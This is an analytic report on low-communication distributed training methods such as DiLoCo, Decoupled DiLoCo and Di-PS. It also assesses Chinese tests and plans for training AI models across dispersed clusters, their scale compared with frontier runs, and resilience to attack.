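The fairer comparison for the 88 percent with eight islands is 58 percent, because Google's existing software can already continue training on fewer chips, as it did for Gemini 2.5. Comparing it with the 27 percent in the top row exaggerates the benefit. The gain is still large, since the same chips would do about 50 percent more work.

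The islands gain so much because a failure interrupts only one of them. In a synchronous run, even a system that can drop the broken part has to pause all the chips while it reorganizes, and with a failure every 26 seconds it spends much of its time paused. With eight islands, the other seven keep training. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, at least one island was always training.

The team trained real models on thousands of chips, not a million, and reduced the amount of data in each batch to match the simulated chip losses. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens under the failure pattern for 1.2 million chips scored almost as well as one trained synchronously without failures, averaging 69.8 against 70.1 on text tasks and 58.6 against 58.7 on image tasks. After further training to follow instructions and solve problems, the model from the failure-prone run did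 better at mathematics but worse on a test of general knowledge.

The simulated failures were scattered and temporary, whereas an attack might permanently destroy every chip at a site. Google DeepMind says that training also continued after the loss of entire islands, which rejoined when they came back online. Losing a whole island is closer to what a dispersed project would face in an attack, though if the island never came back, the project would also lose that island's computing power.

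### Training across the world and over the open internet

Sites on opposite sides of the world could in principle train a model together if they exchanged results infrequently. Suppose two sites 14,500 kilometers apart train a 32-billion-parameter model over a 25 Gbps link. Light in fiber takes at least 72 milliseconds to cover that distance, which is negligible if the sites exchange results every few minutes. Bandwidth is the tighter limit. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full exchange would take about 20 seconds, which would badly slow synchronous training, where sites exchange results at every step. Exchanging once every 100 steps would add an average of only 0.2 seconds per step. Charles and colleagues found no loss of quality when they split training between two groups of chips at 10 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

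Community projects that train over ordinary internet connections have moved to much larger models since 2024. When Prime Intellect published *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024), researchers had tested DiLoCo only up to 400 million parameters, and the company judged that such efforts were still 10 to 100 times smaller than leading models. INTELLECT-1 followed later that year with 10 billion parameters. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that they pretrained over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another.

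Even Covenant-72B used far less compute than a frontier run. Training takes roughly 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's run used about 800 times as much compute. If the smaller model were trained on five times as many tokens, Grok 4's run would still have used about 160 times as much.

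Better connections alone would not close the gap. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 146,000 H100s for 100 days, and volunteers and startups have never assembled anything close to that. A government or a large company might already own enough chips at separate sites. For them, the more important question is how many islands can train one model before adding more stops helping.

### Where low-communication training reaches its limits

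DiLoCo works best with larger batches than synchronous training does. On the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times as large with two islands, and between four and five times as large with four. Larger batches let more chips work at once, which is an advantage when there are few islands. But each doubling of the islands raises the best total batch by only about 27 percent, so each island's share shrinks by more than a third. A project with many islands must therefore either give each one too little work to use its chips efficiently or make the batch so large that much of the extra data is wasted.

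In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues raised the number of islands from eight to 64 while keeping the work per island the same. This took eight times as much computing and data in total, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was tiny, and a larger one would probably make better use of the extra data. Even so, doubling the number of islands clearly does not double the useful computing power.

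Quality also falls as islands are added, because their models drift in different directions. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the islands' changes to the model, called pseudo-gradients, were almost at right angles to one another. Averaging M such changes gives one only 1/√M as long, so with 16 islands the shared model would move a quarter as far as each island did. To counter this, Google averages the lengths and directions separately, then multiplies them. With 16 islands, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tasks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tasks. Eight islands still did better on images, at 37.6, and about the same on text. The team expects larger models and more data to narrow the difference, but it did not test more than 16 islands.

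Finally, each island needs its own fast network and enough memory for the whole model. Prime Intellect says the memory has to hold the parameters, the gradients and the optimizer's running records. In a common setup these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion parameters. That would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, not counting intermediate results. These chips have to exchange data within every layer, so they cannot be scattered across a slow network. An island also needs far more chips than this to process its share of a frontier run in a reasonable time.

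Google DeepMind has tried to relax the memory requirement with a method called DiPaCo. It divides a model into many paths that share some parts, sends each piece of text through a single path, and uses DiLoCo to synchronize the shared parts. No island needs to hold the whole model. According to Prime Intellect, a model with 256 paths of 150 million parameters each outperformed an ordinary model with 1 billion, but those paths were thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

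## What did the Chinese training run across nine clusters show?

In May 2026 a team from China and Singapore reported a low-communication run that trained a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters, with 10,112 accelerators in total (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Di-PS*). The model was eight times as large as the 12-billion-parameter model in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo across the United States. Exchanges between the clusters took only about 6 percent of the time. This is the strongest published evidence that Chinese laboratories can pool separate clusters for one large run. But the run was small by frontier standards, and the nine clusters may not have been at nine different sites.

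### Why the team joined clusters

Five of the thirteen authors work at the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the Chinese military. Most of the others work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and two have posts at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Despite the military connection, the team's reasons for joining clusters are practical, and the paper does not discuss attacks.

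Large clusters of identical accelerators are scarce. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 85 percent of clusters have fewer than 10,000 accelerators. Small clusters are enough for everyday work, because over 98 percent of language-model jobs need fewer than 100 accelerators. An organization with several small clusters can use them separately most of the time and pool them for an occasional large run.

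Small clusters are cheaper to network too. A fast network for 10,000 accelerators needs around 400 switches, while ten separate networks of 1,000 accelerators need 240 in total. Power and cooling limit how many accelerators one building can hold, and a power failure in a small cluster stops fewer of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) give similar reasons in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. They expect models with trillions of parameters to need 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, which would be hard to power and house in one cluster.

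Scarcity may become a weaker reason to spread training across clusters. In October 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon displayed the hardware of a single cluster that can hold more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). That is ten times the peak number in the Di-PS run.

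### How the central server works

As in DiLoCo, each island in Di-PS (here, a cluster) trains alone for many steps before exchanging results. In most earlier systems, the islands average their results directly with each other, so the slowest link delays them all. In Di-PS, each cluster sends its parameters to a central parameter server when it is ready and receives the updated model, so a slow link mainly delays the cluster that uses it.

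The parameter server consists of a leader and several followers, all running on ordinary processors. Each follower stores some of the model's layers. A 100-billion-parameter model needs at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory for the outer optimizer and the incoming parameters, so the team used 16 followers with about 125 gigabytes each. The leader coordinates when and where the clusters send their data, but the parameters never pass through it.

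Like Google's syncer, the leader allows a short grace window before each update. A long wait holds up the clusters that have already sent their parameters, while a short one makes latecomers miss the round. If requests arrive at an average rate λ, and missing a round costs a cluster C seconds, the expected cost of waiting τ seconds is:

τ + C × e^(−λτ)

This is lowest when τ = ln(Cλ) / λ. If a request arrives every 60 seconds on average and a missed round loses 245 seconds, the best wait is about 84 seconds. If Cλ is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

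Clusters that train out of step can destabilize the model, because some send updates based on an old version. Li and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters of different speeds. Out-of-step DiLoCo without safeguards failed to train the model properly, while Di-PS trained it stably even when the clusters' speeds differed by up to 200 percent.

One safeguard is a filter for abnormal updates. The leader measures the length G of each cluster's pseudo-gradient, its total change to the model since the last exchange. It also keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of past lengths, and gives each update a score:

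E = (G − μ) / σ

The leader rejects an update whose score is more than three times the highest recent score. If μ is 10, σ is 2 and the highest recent score is 1.5, the leader rejects any update longer than 19. It averages the remaining updates, weighting each by the number of tokens its cluster has processed, then limits the length of the average and applies DiLoCo's outer optimizer. The filter checks only length, so a faulty update of normal length would pass.

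### The 33-day run

The nine clusters differed considerably. In the table, the speed per accelerator is each cluster's peak speed divided by its number of accelerators. The days in the run are the number of failures multiplied by the average time between them, so they are approximate:

| Cluster | Accelerators | Peak speed per accelerator (trillion FLOP per second) | Failures | Days in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
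| A (five clusters) | 1,024 each | 370 | 3 in total | 33 |
| B | 896 | 370 | 1 | 33 |
| C | 1,472 | 224 | 4 | 29 |
| D | 448 | 512 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 2,176 | 220 | 31 | 28 |

Cluster D seems to have taken part for only about six days, so the run had all 10,112 accelerators for at most that long. The paper does not name the chips. It calls them NPUs, a term often used for Chinese accelerators, but it also uses that term for Nvidia's GPUs. Their speeds match neither Nvidia's A100 (312 trillion FLOP per second) nor its H100 (about 990), which suggests that other companies made them. The nine clusters' combined peak speed was equal to that of about 3,300 H100s.

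The clusters exchanged results with the server about every two hours. The slowest cluster needed 440 seconds for each exchange, or about 6 percent of two hours: 195 to send the parameters, 110 for the update and 135 to receive the new model. The fastest needed 237 seconds, or about 3 percent.

The servers had ordinary network connections of 10 to 25 Gbps. After testing different formats, Li and colleagues chose to send 2 bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes for the whole model. That averages only 0.22 Gbps in each direction over two hours, but the data moved in much faster bursts. Cluster C sent its parameters in 60 seconds, which requires about 27 Gbps, so it must have used several of the servers' connections at once. The total bandwidth between clusters was probably higher than 25 Gbps, though still tiny compared with the dedicated links between American sites.

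The 6 percent covers only the exchanges between clusters. The whole run took about 6 × 100 billion × 2.3 trillion, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 33 days, that is 15 percent of the nine clusters' combined peak speed, or 16 percent if each cluster counts only for the days it seems to have taken part. The true utilization may have been higher, because the table gives each cluster's largest size and some may have been smaller at times. But Li and colleagues quote 38 to 41 percent for Meta's Llama 3 as an example of how hard it is to use large clusters well. At 40 percent, the same accelerators would have finished in about two weeks. The exchanges explain little of the difference, so most of it must have arisen inside the clusters or while they were not training.

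### How good the model was

Li and colleagues compared the finished model with three open models from 2024:

| Test | Di-PS model, 100 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 83.4 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 81.4 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 83.5 | 68.8 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
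| MBPP (programming) | 72.0 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 93.2 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

The model beat the smaller Llama on all seven tests and the larger one on five, but lost to Qwen2.5 on five. So the run produced a useful model, about as good as the best open models of 2024. The scores cannot show whether splitting the training made the model worse, because these models also differ in their data and design. That would require a comparison with the same model trained in a single cluster, which the team did not do at this size.

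The model may also have been trained before the Di-PS run began. The run used less than a sixth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Better data might explain how the model did so well with so few tokens, but so might earlier training, since the paper's description of the algorithm begins with an "initial pretrained model". If the run did continue from an existing model, the scores partly reflect that earlier training.

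The controlled comparisons are at 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 16 clusters. At 14 billion, the Di-PS model averaged 72.3 on BBH, MMLU and DROP, the same as a model trained with ordinary data parallelism, while synchronous DiLoCo averaged 68.8. This is the paper's best evidence that Di-PS preserves quality. The results at 1 billion are less informative because all three methods scored 26 or 27 percent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 percent.

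A low communication overhead does not guarantee a good model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small run across three supercomputers that exchanged results every 1,000 steps, using a system built on DiLoCo. Communication also took 6 percent of the time, but after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 reached by training in one place. In tests of Di-PS on the 1-billion-parameter model, intervals of 64 and 128 steps worked about equally well, and longer ones slowed learning. Li and colleagues do not give the interval in steps for the large run. If a step took 20 seconds, two hours would be 360 steps. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate longer intervals better, so an interval of that length may have done little harm.

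### Real failures

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo mostly with simulated failures, whereas the Di-PS run had 41 real cluster failures in 33 days. Cluster E, which was newly built, had 31 of them. The most common cause was a breakdown in communication among the accelerators inside a cluster, which happened 17 times and took 42 minutes to fix on average. Failures of the software that manages the clusters took longest to fix, at 160 minutes each.

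The clusters spent a total of about 49 hours recovering from failures, less than 1 percent of their combined time, not counting any work lost since the last checkpoint. In Di-PS, the other clusters kept training while one recovered. In a synchronous run that could not continue on fewer accelerators, every failure would have stopped all nine clusters, and the same 49 hours would have taken up about 6 percent of the run.

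Clusters also joined or left on six planned occasions. A new cluster downloads the current model from the followers and starts training. Every cluster sends the leader a regular signal, and the leader drops any cluster that misses three in a row.

The parameter server failed four times. Three of the failures affected followers, which recovered in about three minutes. The fourth stopped the leader for 44 minutes, during which the clusters kept training but could not exchange results. An outage of that length does little damage when exchanges are two hours apart. Detecting the fault probably took up almost all of the 44 minutes. When the team deliberately stopped the leader in a test with a model of the same size, the management software took 39 minutes to detect the failure and 13 seconds to restart the program.

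A restart is possible because each follower saves a checkpoint after every update, and the leader's records take up less than 100 kilobytes. But all the failures in the run were accidents that took hours at most to repair, whereas an attack could destroy the servers along with their checkpoints.

### How far it was from a frontier run

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 70 times as large as the Chinese run, and Grok 4's was about 360 times as large. The nine clusters would need six and a half years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed they achieved. Colossus 2 has about 450 times their combined computing power, and even Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 30 times as much as the nine clusters.

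Adding clusters would help up to a point. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, 16 clusters processed tokens at over 98 percent of the speed they would have reached without exchanges. In the large run, the followers were idle more than 95 percent of the time, so they could have served more clusters. But finishing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take more than 200 clusters like these, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a central server may struggle with hundreds. The speed test also does not show how much the model learns from each token, which tends to fall as clusters are added.

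The type of model also matters. The Di-PS model is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The Shanghai laboratory released one, Intern-S1-Pro, in February 2026. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it has 1 trillion parameters but uses about 22 billion at a time.

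With such a model, clusters would do less calculation per token than in the Di-PS run but would have ten times as many parameters to exchange. If every stage took ten times as long, the slowest cluster would need 73 minutes for each exchange. To keep the overhead near 6 percent, the team would then have to exchange results only once every 20 hours or use about ten times as many servers and connections. The team could also send the parameters in pieces while the accelerators keep calculating, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Di-PS does not do this, but Li and colleagues consider the two methods compatible.

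### Nine clusters or nine sites?

Li and colleagues present Di-PS as a system for clusters in different places, but they don't report in the paper or its appendices where the nine clusters were, how far apart they were, or how long signals took to travel between them. The five A clusters had the same size, chip speed and network design, so they could have been five sections of one facility. The connection speeds of 10 to 25 Gbps don't show whether the clusters were far apart, because those speeds are also common for servers in the same building.

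Because the clusters exchanged data two hours apart, the run would probably have gone about as well with them spread across China, given equal bandwidth. Their locations are crucial for protection against attack, however, because one strike or power failure might stop all nine if they were on one campus.

The Shanghai laboratory's DeepLink platform is linked to major supercomputing and AI centers across China, according to Cheng and Dong (2026) in *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台 破解科研算力孤岛难题*. PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025), which relays a report by Xinhua Finance, states that DeepLink has been used to train models of hundreds of billions of parameters across centers over 1,000 kilometers apart. Its example is a connection of more than 1,500 kilometers between Shanghai and Jinan. The two cities are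 about 725 kilometers apart in a straight line, so the figure is presumably the length of the fiber route. PANews names no model and gives no training speed, and neither account links DeepLink to the Di-PS run.

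## What have Chinese network operators reported, and is China's compute in fact spread out?

China's state-owned network operators have trained large models across linked data centers at nearly the speed of a single site. These were speed tests on about a thousand GPUs at most, and the operators have not named a finished model from them. China's AI chips are spread over many sites and owners, so the country has good reason to pool them. But its leading developers mostly describe training on single clusters, and the government wants single clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

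### The operators' training tests

China Telecom has reported the largest tests. In one, 1,024 GPUs trained a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 kilometers of fiber in Tianjin, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Another used the same number of GPUs over 500 kilometers of fiber between Tianjin and Beijing, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. China Mobile tested a 240-kilometer link in Wuhan with Huawei, as Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile completes first test of remote storage and computing via HIC-OTN* describes. The operators measured the speeds themselves:

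| Operator | Length of fiber | GPUs | Parameters | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion | over 95% |
| China Telecom | 500 km | 1,024 | 177 billion | 97–99% |
| China Mobile | 240 km | 64 | hundreds of billions | over 99% |

In both China Telecom tests, engineers looped the signal back and forth to reach 120 and 500 kilometers, which is farther than the buildings were from each other. This reproduces the delay of a long link, so the speeds are still informative. But Beijing and Tianjin are neighboring cities, so the test does not show that China Telecom has GPUs 500 kilometers apart working on one model.

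*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical account of a China Telecom test. A team from China Telecom and Huawei trained on 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart and lost 3 percent of the speed. The test took place before they submitted the paper in June 2025. It may be the same Tianjin set-up, in which case the 120 kilometers would again be the length of the fiber. The team calls its test the first production deployment of training across data centers, but Google had trained Gemini Ultra that way by 2023.

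The 500-kilometer test went well partly because the link was fast for the size of the model. At 2 bytes per value, the gradients of a 177-billion-parameter model come to 354 gigabytes, which the 3.2-terabit-per-second link could send in about 0.9 seconds. The GPUs' own network connections together had 32 times the capacity of the long link. Keeping that ratio for 100,000 GPUs would require about 312 terabits per second between the sites, which is less than Microsoft and Meta plan for their networks.

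The Tianjin test also showed that synchronous training is sensitive to link faults. Losing one 800-Gbps channel could cut computing efficiency by over 40 percent, and an interruption of more than 100 milliseconds could halt the run. China Telecom therefore built the network to switch to another route within 50 milliseconds.

China Mobile's test was instead meant to let customers rent GPUs without sending private data to the operator. Sixteen GPUs on the customer's side ran the data through the first part of the model and sent only intermediate results to 48 GPUs at China Mobile's center. Splitting the model this way, called pipeline parallelism, protects the customer's data but would make a run more fragile under attack.

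China Unicom's part is harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues report that it joined China Telecom and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the test over 1,500 kilometers that used different kinds of chips. They complain that Chinese organizations announce many such results but disclose few details. China Unicom also sends jobs between Shanghai and western China for the AI company SenseTime, according to Xinhua's *“联”通长三角的数智新动能* (2026). That kind of scheduling sends each job to a center with free capacity and does not require two centers to train the same model.

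### The claim of 98 percent efficiency over 2,000 kilometers

The best-known Chinese claim concerns the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It is a research network on which universities and companies can test new technology, and it reaches 40 cities over 55,000 kilometers of fiber. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on the vendor blog Introl, instead describes it as the world's largest distributed AI computing network, with 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center.

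The official account, by Jin (2025) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, is *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运*. It reports that when the facility formally opened on December 3, 2025, its engineers demonstrated the network by sending 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Wuhan in about 1.6 hours, which requires about 100 gigabits per second. Jin puts the time over the traditional internet at 699 days. That implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, so the comparison exaggerates the new network's advantage.

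A second demonstration is more relevant to training, because synchronous training needs bandwidth that holds up under competing traffic. The engineers opened two 50-Gbps channels, one with reserved capacity and one without, and added competing traffic. The reserved channel kept its full speed, while the ordinary one fell from about 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps.

The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, also said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters or more takes over 500,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds on the facility's network with reserved capacity. Without reserved capacity, competing traffic adds more than 20 seconds to each step. At those speeds, a full run would take about 93 days with reserved capacity and at least 116 days longer without it. Liu did not say that anyone had completed such a run. Jin gives the 98 percent figure in the same passage, again without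 naming a model.

The figure probably comes from a much smaller test that Zhou and colleagues published four months earlier. They used 24 Nvidia H20 GPUs, with 2,000 kilometers of fiber between clusters, to train a 101-billion-parameter model. The test divided the model's layers between two clusters:

| Set-up | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, small batch | 60.7 | 100% |
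| Two sites, small batch | 68.4 | 89% |
| The same, with competing traffic | 171.1 | 35% |
| The same, with competing traffic and reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, small batch, sending data during calculation | 64.4 | 94% |
| One site, large batch | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two sites, large batch | 214.8 | 98% |

The 98 percent result depends on the large batch. Distance added 7.7 seconds to a step with the small batch and 4.4 seconds with the large one. Because a step with the large batch took more than three times as long, the delay was a much smaller share of it. Enlarging the batch is useful only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra data adds little to each step.

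The test measured speed over short periods and did not produce a finished model. With the large batch, the 24 GPUs processed nearly 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, they would have needed about seven and a half years to process the 2.3 trillion tokens used in the Di-PS run. The steps also took much longer than the 16 seconds Liu gave, so that figure must come from another test or from a calculation for more chips.

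### DiLoCoX and very slow links

*DiLoCoX*, a 2025 paper by researchers from China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs, describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over far slower links of 1 Gbps. Sending 2 bytes for each parameter over such a link takes almost half an hour, which makes synchronous training impractical.

Like DiLoCo, the method lets groups of chips train independently between exchanges of updates. It divides the model's layers among the chips in each group, so no single chip has to hold the whole model. It also compresses the updates and sends them while the next round of training runs, so each update arrives one round late. The paper reports training 357 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training over the same links, with little loss of quality.

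The factor of 357 mostly reflects how badly synchronous training works at 1 Gbps, rather than how close DiLoCoX comes to the speed of a good cluster. The experiment supports the idea that a model of this size can train over ordinary connections, but the team simulated the slow links by limiting the bandwidth between machines and did not train across distant data centers.

### Faster fiber

Chinese operators have also set records for sending data over long distances. These tests did not involve AI training, but they are relevant to what a later training network could do.

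China Mobile sent 1.6 terabits per second on a single wavelength of light through 960 kilometers of fiber, according to *中国移动光传输技术试验实现新突破* (Gao, 2026). At that speed, the 400 gigabytes of gradients in the earlier 100-billion-parameter example would take 2 seconds to send. A fiber can carry many wavelengths at once. The test used a standard type of fiber, so China Mobile might get much more bandwidth from existing routes by replacing the equipment at their ends.

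In 2025 China Mobile reported a data transfer at 70 Gbps over 5,000 kilometers, according to China Electronics News' *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025). At that rate, sending the same 400 gigabytes would take 46 seconds, far too long for synchronous training. But 70 Gbps is ample for low-communication methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which by the earlier calculation would need only about 17 Gbps for a model with 2 trillion parameters.

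*China Achieves Breakthrough in Long-Distance Data Transmission* (Sputnik, November 2026) reported the first two-way, real-time transmission over 1,000 kilometers of hollow-core fiber. Light travels almost 50 percent faster in this fiber than in glass because it passes through air. Sputnik does not name the operator. The distance is 50 times that of China Telecom's 2024 test, which carried over 100 terabits per second in one direction over 20 kilometers, according to *China Telecom with ZTE demo single-wavelength 1.2T bps hollow-core fiber transmission system* (IEEE ComSoc, 2024).

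Hollow-core fiber would save about 1.6 milliseconds on a 1,000-kilometer trip. That matters for services that need an immediate answer, but it makes very little difference to a training step of 5 or 20 seconds.

### The claim that China was first

In 2024 several news sites reported that China had become the first country to train a single generative AI model across several data centers. The claim comes from a post on X by Patrick Moorhead, an American technology analyst. According to Morales's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*, Moorhead learned of it in a conversation about a confidential meeting that was presumably on another subject.

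Moorhead named no model, developer or location, so nobody can check what happened. The claim to be first is wrong as it stands, because Google had already described training Gemini Ultra across data centers in 2023. It might be true if limited to training on several makes of GPU at distant sites. Chinese developers have more reason to attempt this because they cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Even so, the post adds nothing to the evidence from later tests, for which the number of chips and the distance were at least reported.

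### From network tests to production training

The Chinese evidence falls into five levels, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Level | Chinese examples | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer without training | China Mobile over 960 and 5,000 km; hollow-core fiber; the Future Network Test Facility's opening | Whether training works over the link |
| Speed test with few chips or imitated links | China Mobile in Wuhan; Zhou and colleagues; DiLoCoX | Whether it works with thousands of chips |
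| Speed test with about 1,000 GPUs | China Telecom over 120 and 500 km | Whether a long run would succeed |
| Finished model from several clusters | Di-PS | How far apart the clusters were |
| Finished, named model from distant sites | None published | |

The gap between the last two levels matters most for protection against attack. Di-PS kept about 10,000 accelerators working together for part of a 33-day run, and China Telecom kept about 1,000 GPUs synchronized over long fiber. Nobody in China has published a run that did both. The reports on the Shanghai laboratory's DeepLink platform come closest, but they do not identify the models.

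Combining the two looks feasible, because the Di-PS clusters exchanged results so rarely that they could have used much worse links than the operators have tested. China has not shown publicly that it has used the method to train an important model at sites an attacker would have to strike separately.

### The national computing network

These tests are part of a larger government program. China is building data centers in its western regions, where land and renewable energy are plentiful, to serve the richer cities of the east under a 2022 policy called "East Data, West Computing". The government also wants to join the country's data centers into a national computing network. In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo listed computing networks alongside water and power networks as infrastructure to strengthen, according to *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* (李, 2026).

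The official action plan *算力互联互通行动计划* calls for linking data centers to use public computing power more efficiently. By 2026, national, regional and industry platforms are to connect the public computing resources of China's leading providers. By 2028, standard connections are to cover public computing across most of the country, so that customers can find and use capacity as they need it. Operators could achieve most of this by sending each customer's job to a center with room for it, without splitting a training run between centers.

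Introl reports that Chinese developers announced over 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that some of the finished ones used as little as 20 percent of their capacity. Many local governments had built AI centers as public infrastructure. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a small, mixed and scattered supply of advanced chips. They want to pool these chips mainly for companies that adapt existing models to their own needs, which typically takes a few dozen GPUs for a few days.

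Saving energy is the other main aim. Managers at China Mobile's center in Inner Mongolia plan to schedule more training when solar power is plentiful and to run less-urgent work at night when there is wind, according to *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (Guo, 2026).

American export controls provide a third motive. In *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the embargo on advanced GPUs as one reason to develop long-distance computing, because the embargo limits the computing power of a single center. In *数算融合网络技术发展研究*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend large-scale cooperation between centers to overcome the shortage of computing power at individual sites. Liu directs the Future Network Test Facility.

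None of these Chinese sources lists protection from attack as an aim. The nearest statements come from foreign trade publications. All About Industries' *China tests CENI, its new data highway* says that Beijing considers nationwide computing power crucial for national defence, but this may only mean that the armed forces need computing power. Introl lists having no single point of failure as an advantage of spreading out compute, but the official account of the facility does not claim this.

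This silence is only weak evidence about China's intentions, since a government preparing for attacks on its data centers might not say so. But the economic motives are enough to explain the whole program, so a foreign government could not infer from the network alone that China was preparing to keep training AI during an attack.

### How spread out the hardware is

China had 2,185 × 10¹⁸ operations per second of AI computing power in June 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to figures 李 reports. If these are 16-bit operations, the usual measure, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which comes to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, would then hold only about 5 percent of the national total.

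By this measure, China's computing power is widely spread. It is also small by American standards, since Colossus 2 alone would equal about two-thirds of the Chinese total. To match the largest American site, a developer would have to gather most of the AI chips in China, including those already serving customers.

The chips also vary widely. China Unicom's center in Qinghai has more than 10,000 Chinese-made chips from seven brands, according to Xinhua's *绿电赋能国产算力* (2026). Each brand tends to have its own software, so different brands are hard to use together even inside one building. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues added a few Chinese chips to 24 H20 GPUs and kept about 95 percent of the original speed per chip. The differences would be much harder to manage with thousands of chips from several brands.

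New sites range widely in size. China Unicom plans five centers around the Yangtze delta with a combined power of nearly 600 megawatts, according to Xinhua. Together they would use less power than one of the world's largest data centers. China Mobile is planning campuses of around a gigawatt and has signed contracts for over 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to 钛媒体's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施，AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026). It plans several training centers with 10,000 chips or more and a dispersed network for inference, the use of trained models to answer requests.

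Large sites may also end up close together, because the national program steers them towards eight hubs. China Mobile's center with about 20,000 accelerators and Huawei's much larger data center are both in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Two sites owned by different companies may still share a regional power grid.

### The move to larger clusters

The government plans larger clusters as well as better links between them. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). That week the cloud company JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads announced that they would build a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made GPUs.

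Sugon is further along. It presented its 100,000-accelerator system in July 2026 and has connected it to the national computing network, according to Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026). 李 reports that by September Sugon had also tested its internal network technology in a cluster of that size. The connection to the national network lets customers elsewhere use the system, but the system is still in one place.

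Other companies are building on a smaller scale. SenseTime plans five clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese-made accelerators each within two years. If it put them at different sites and learned to train across them, it would have more protection than a company with one cluster of 50,000. It has not announced a plan to use them for a single training run.

### Where developers train their models

The operators' tests between data centers are far from normal practice, even at China Telecom. The company has its own long-distance network and experience of multi-site training, but it reported using a single cluster for its main model, Xing4.1-Preview. The model, released in November 2026, has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. China Telecom trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, eight times as many accelerators as in its tests between data centers,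 according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

China's best-known AI companies disclose less. DeepSeek's report on V3, published in December 2024, describes one cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 also describes a cluster of H800s but doesn't give its size. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 doesn't describe the training hardware. None of the three gives a location. These reports don't cover the companies' newer and larger models, which may well have needed more than one cluster.

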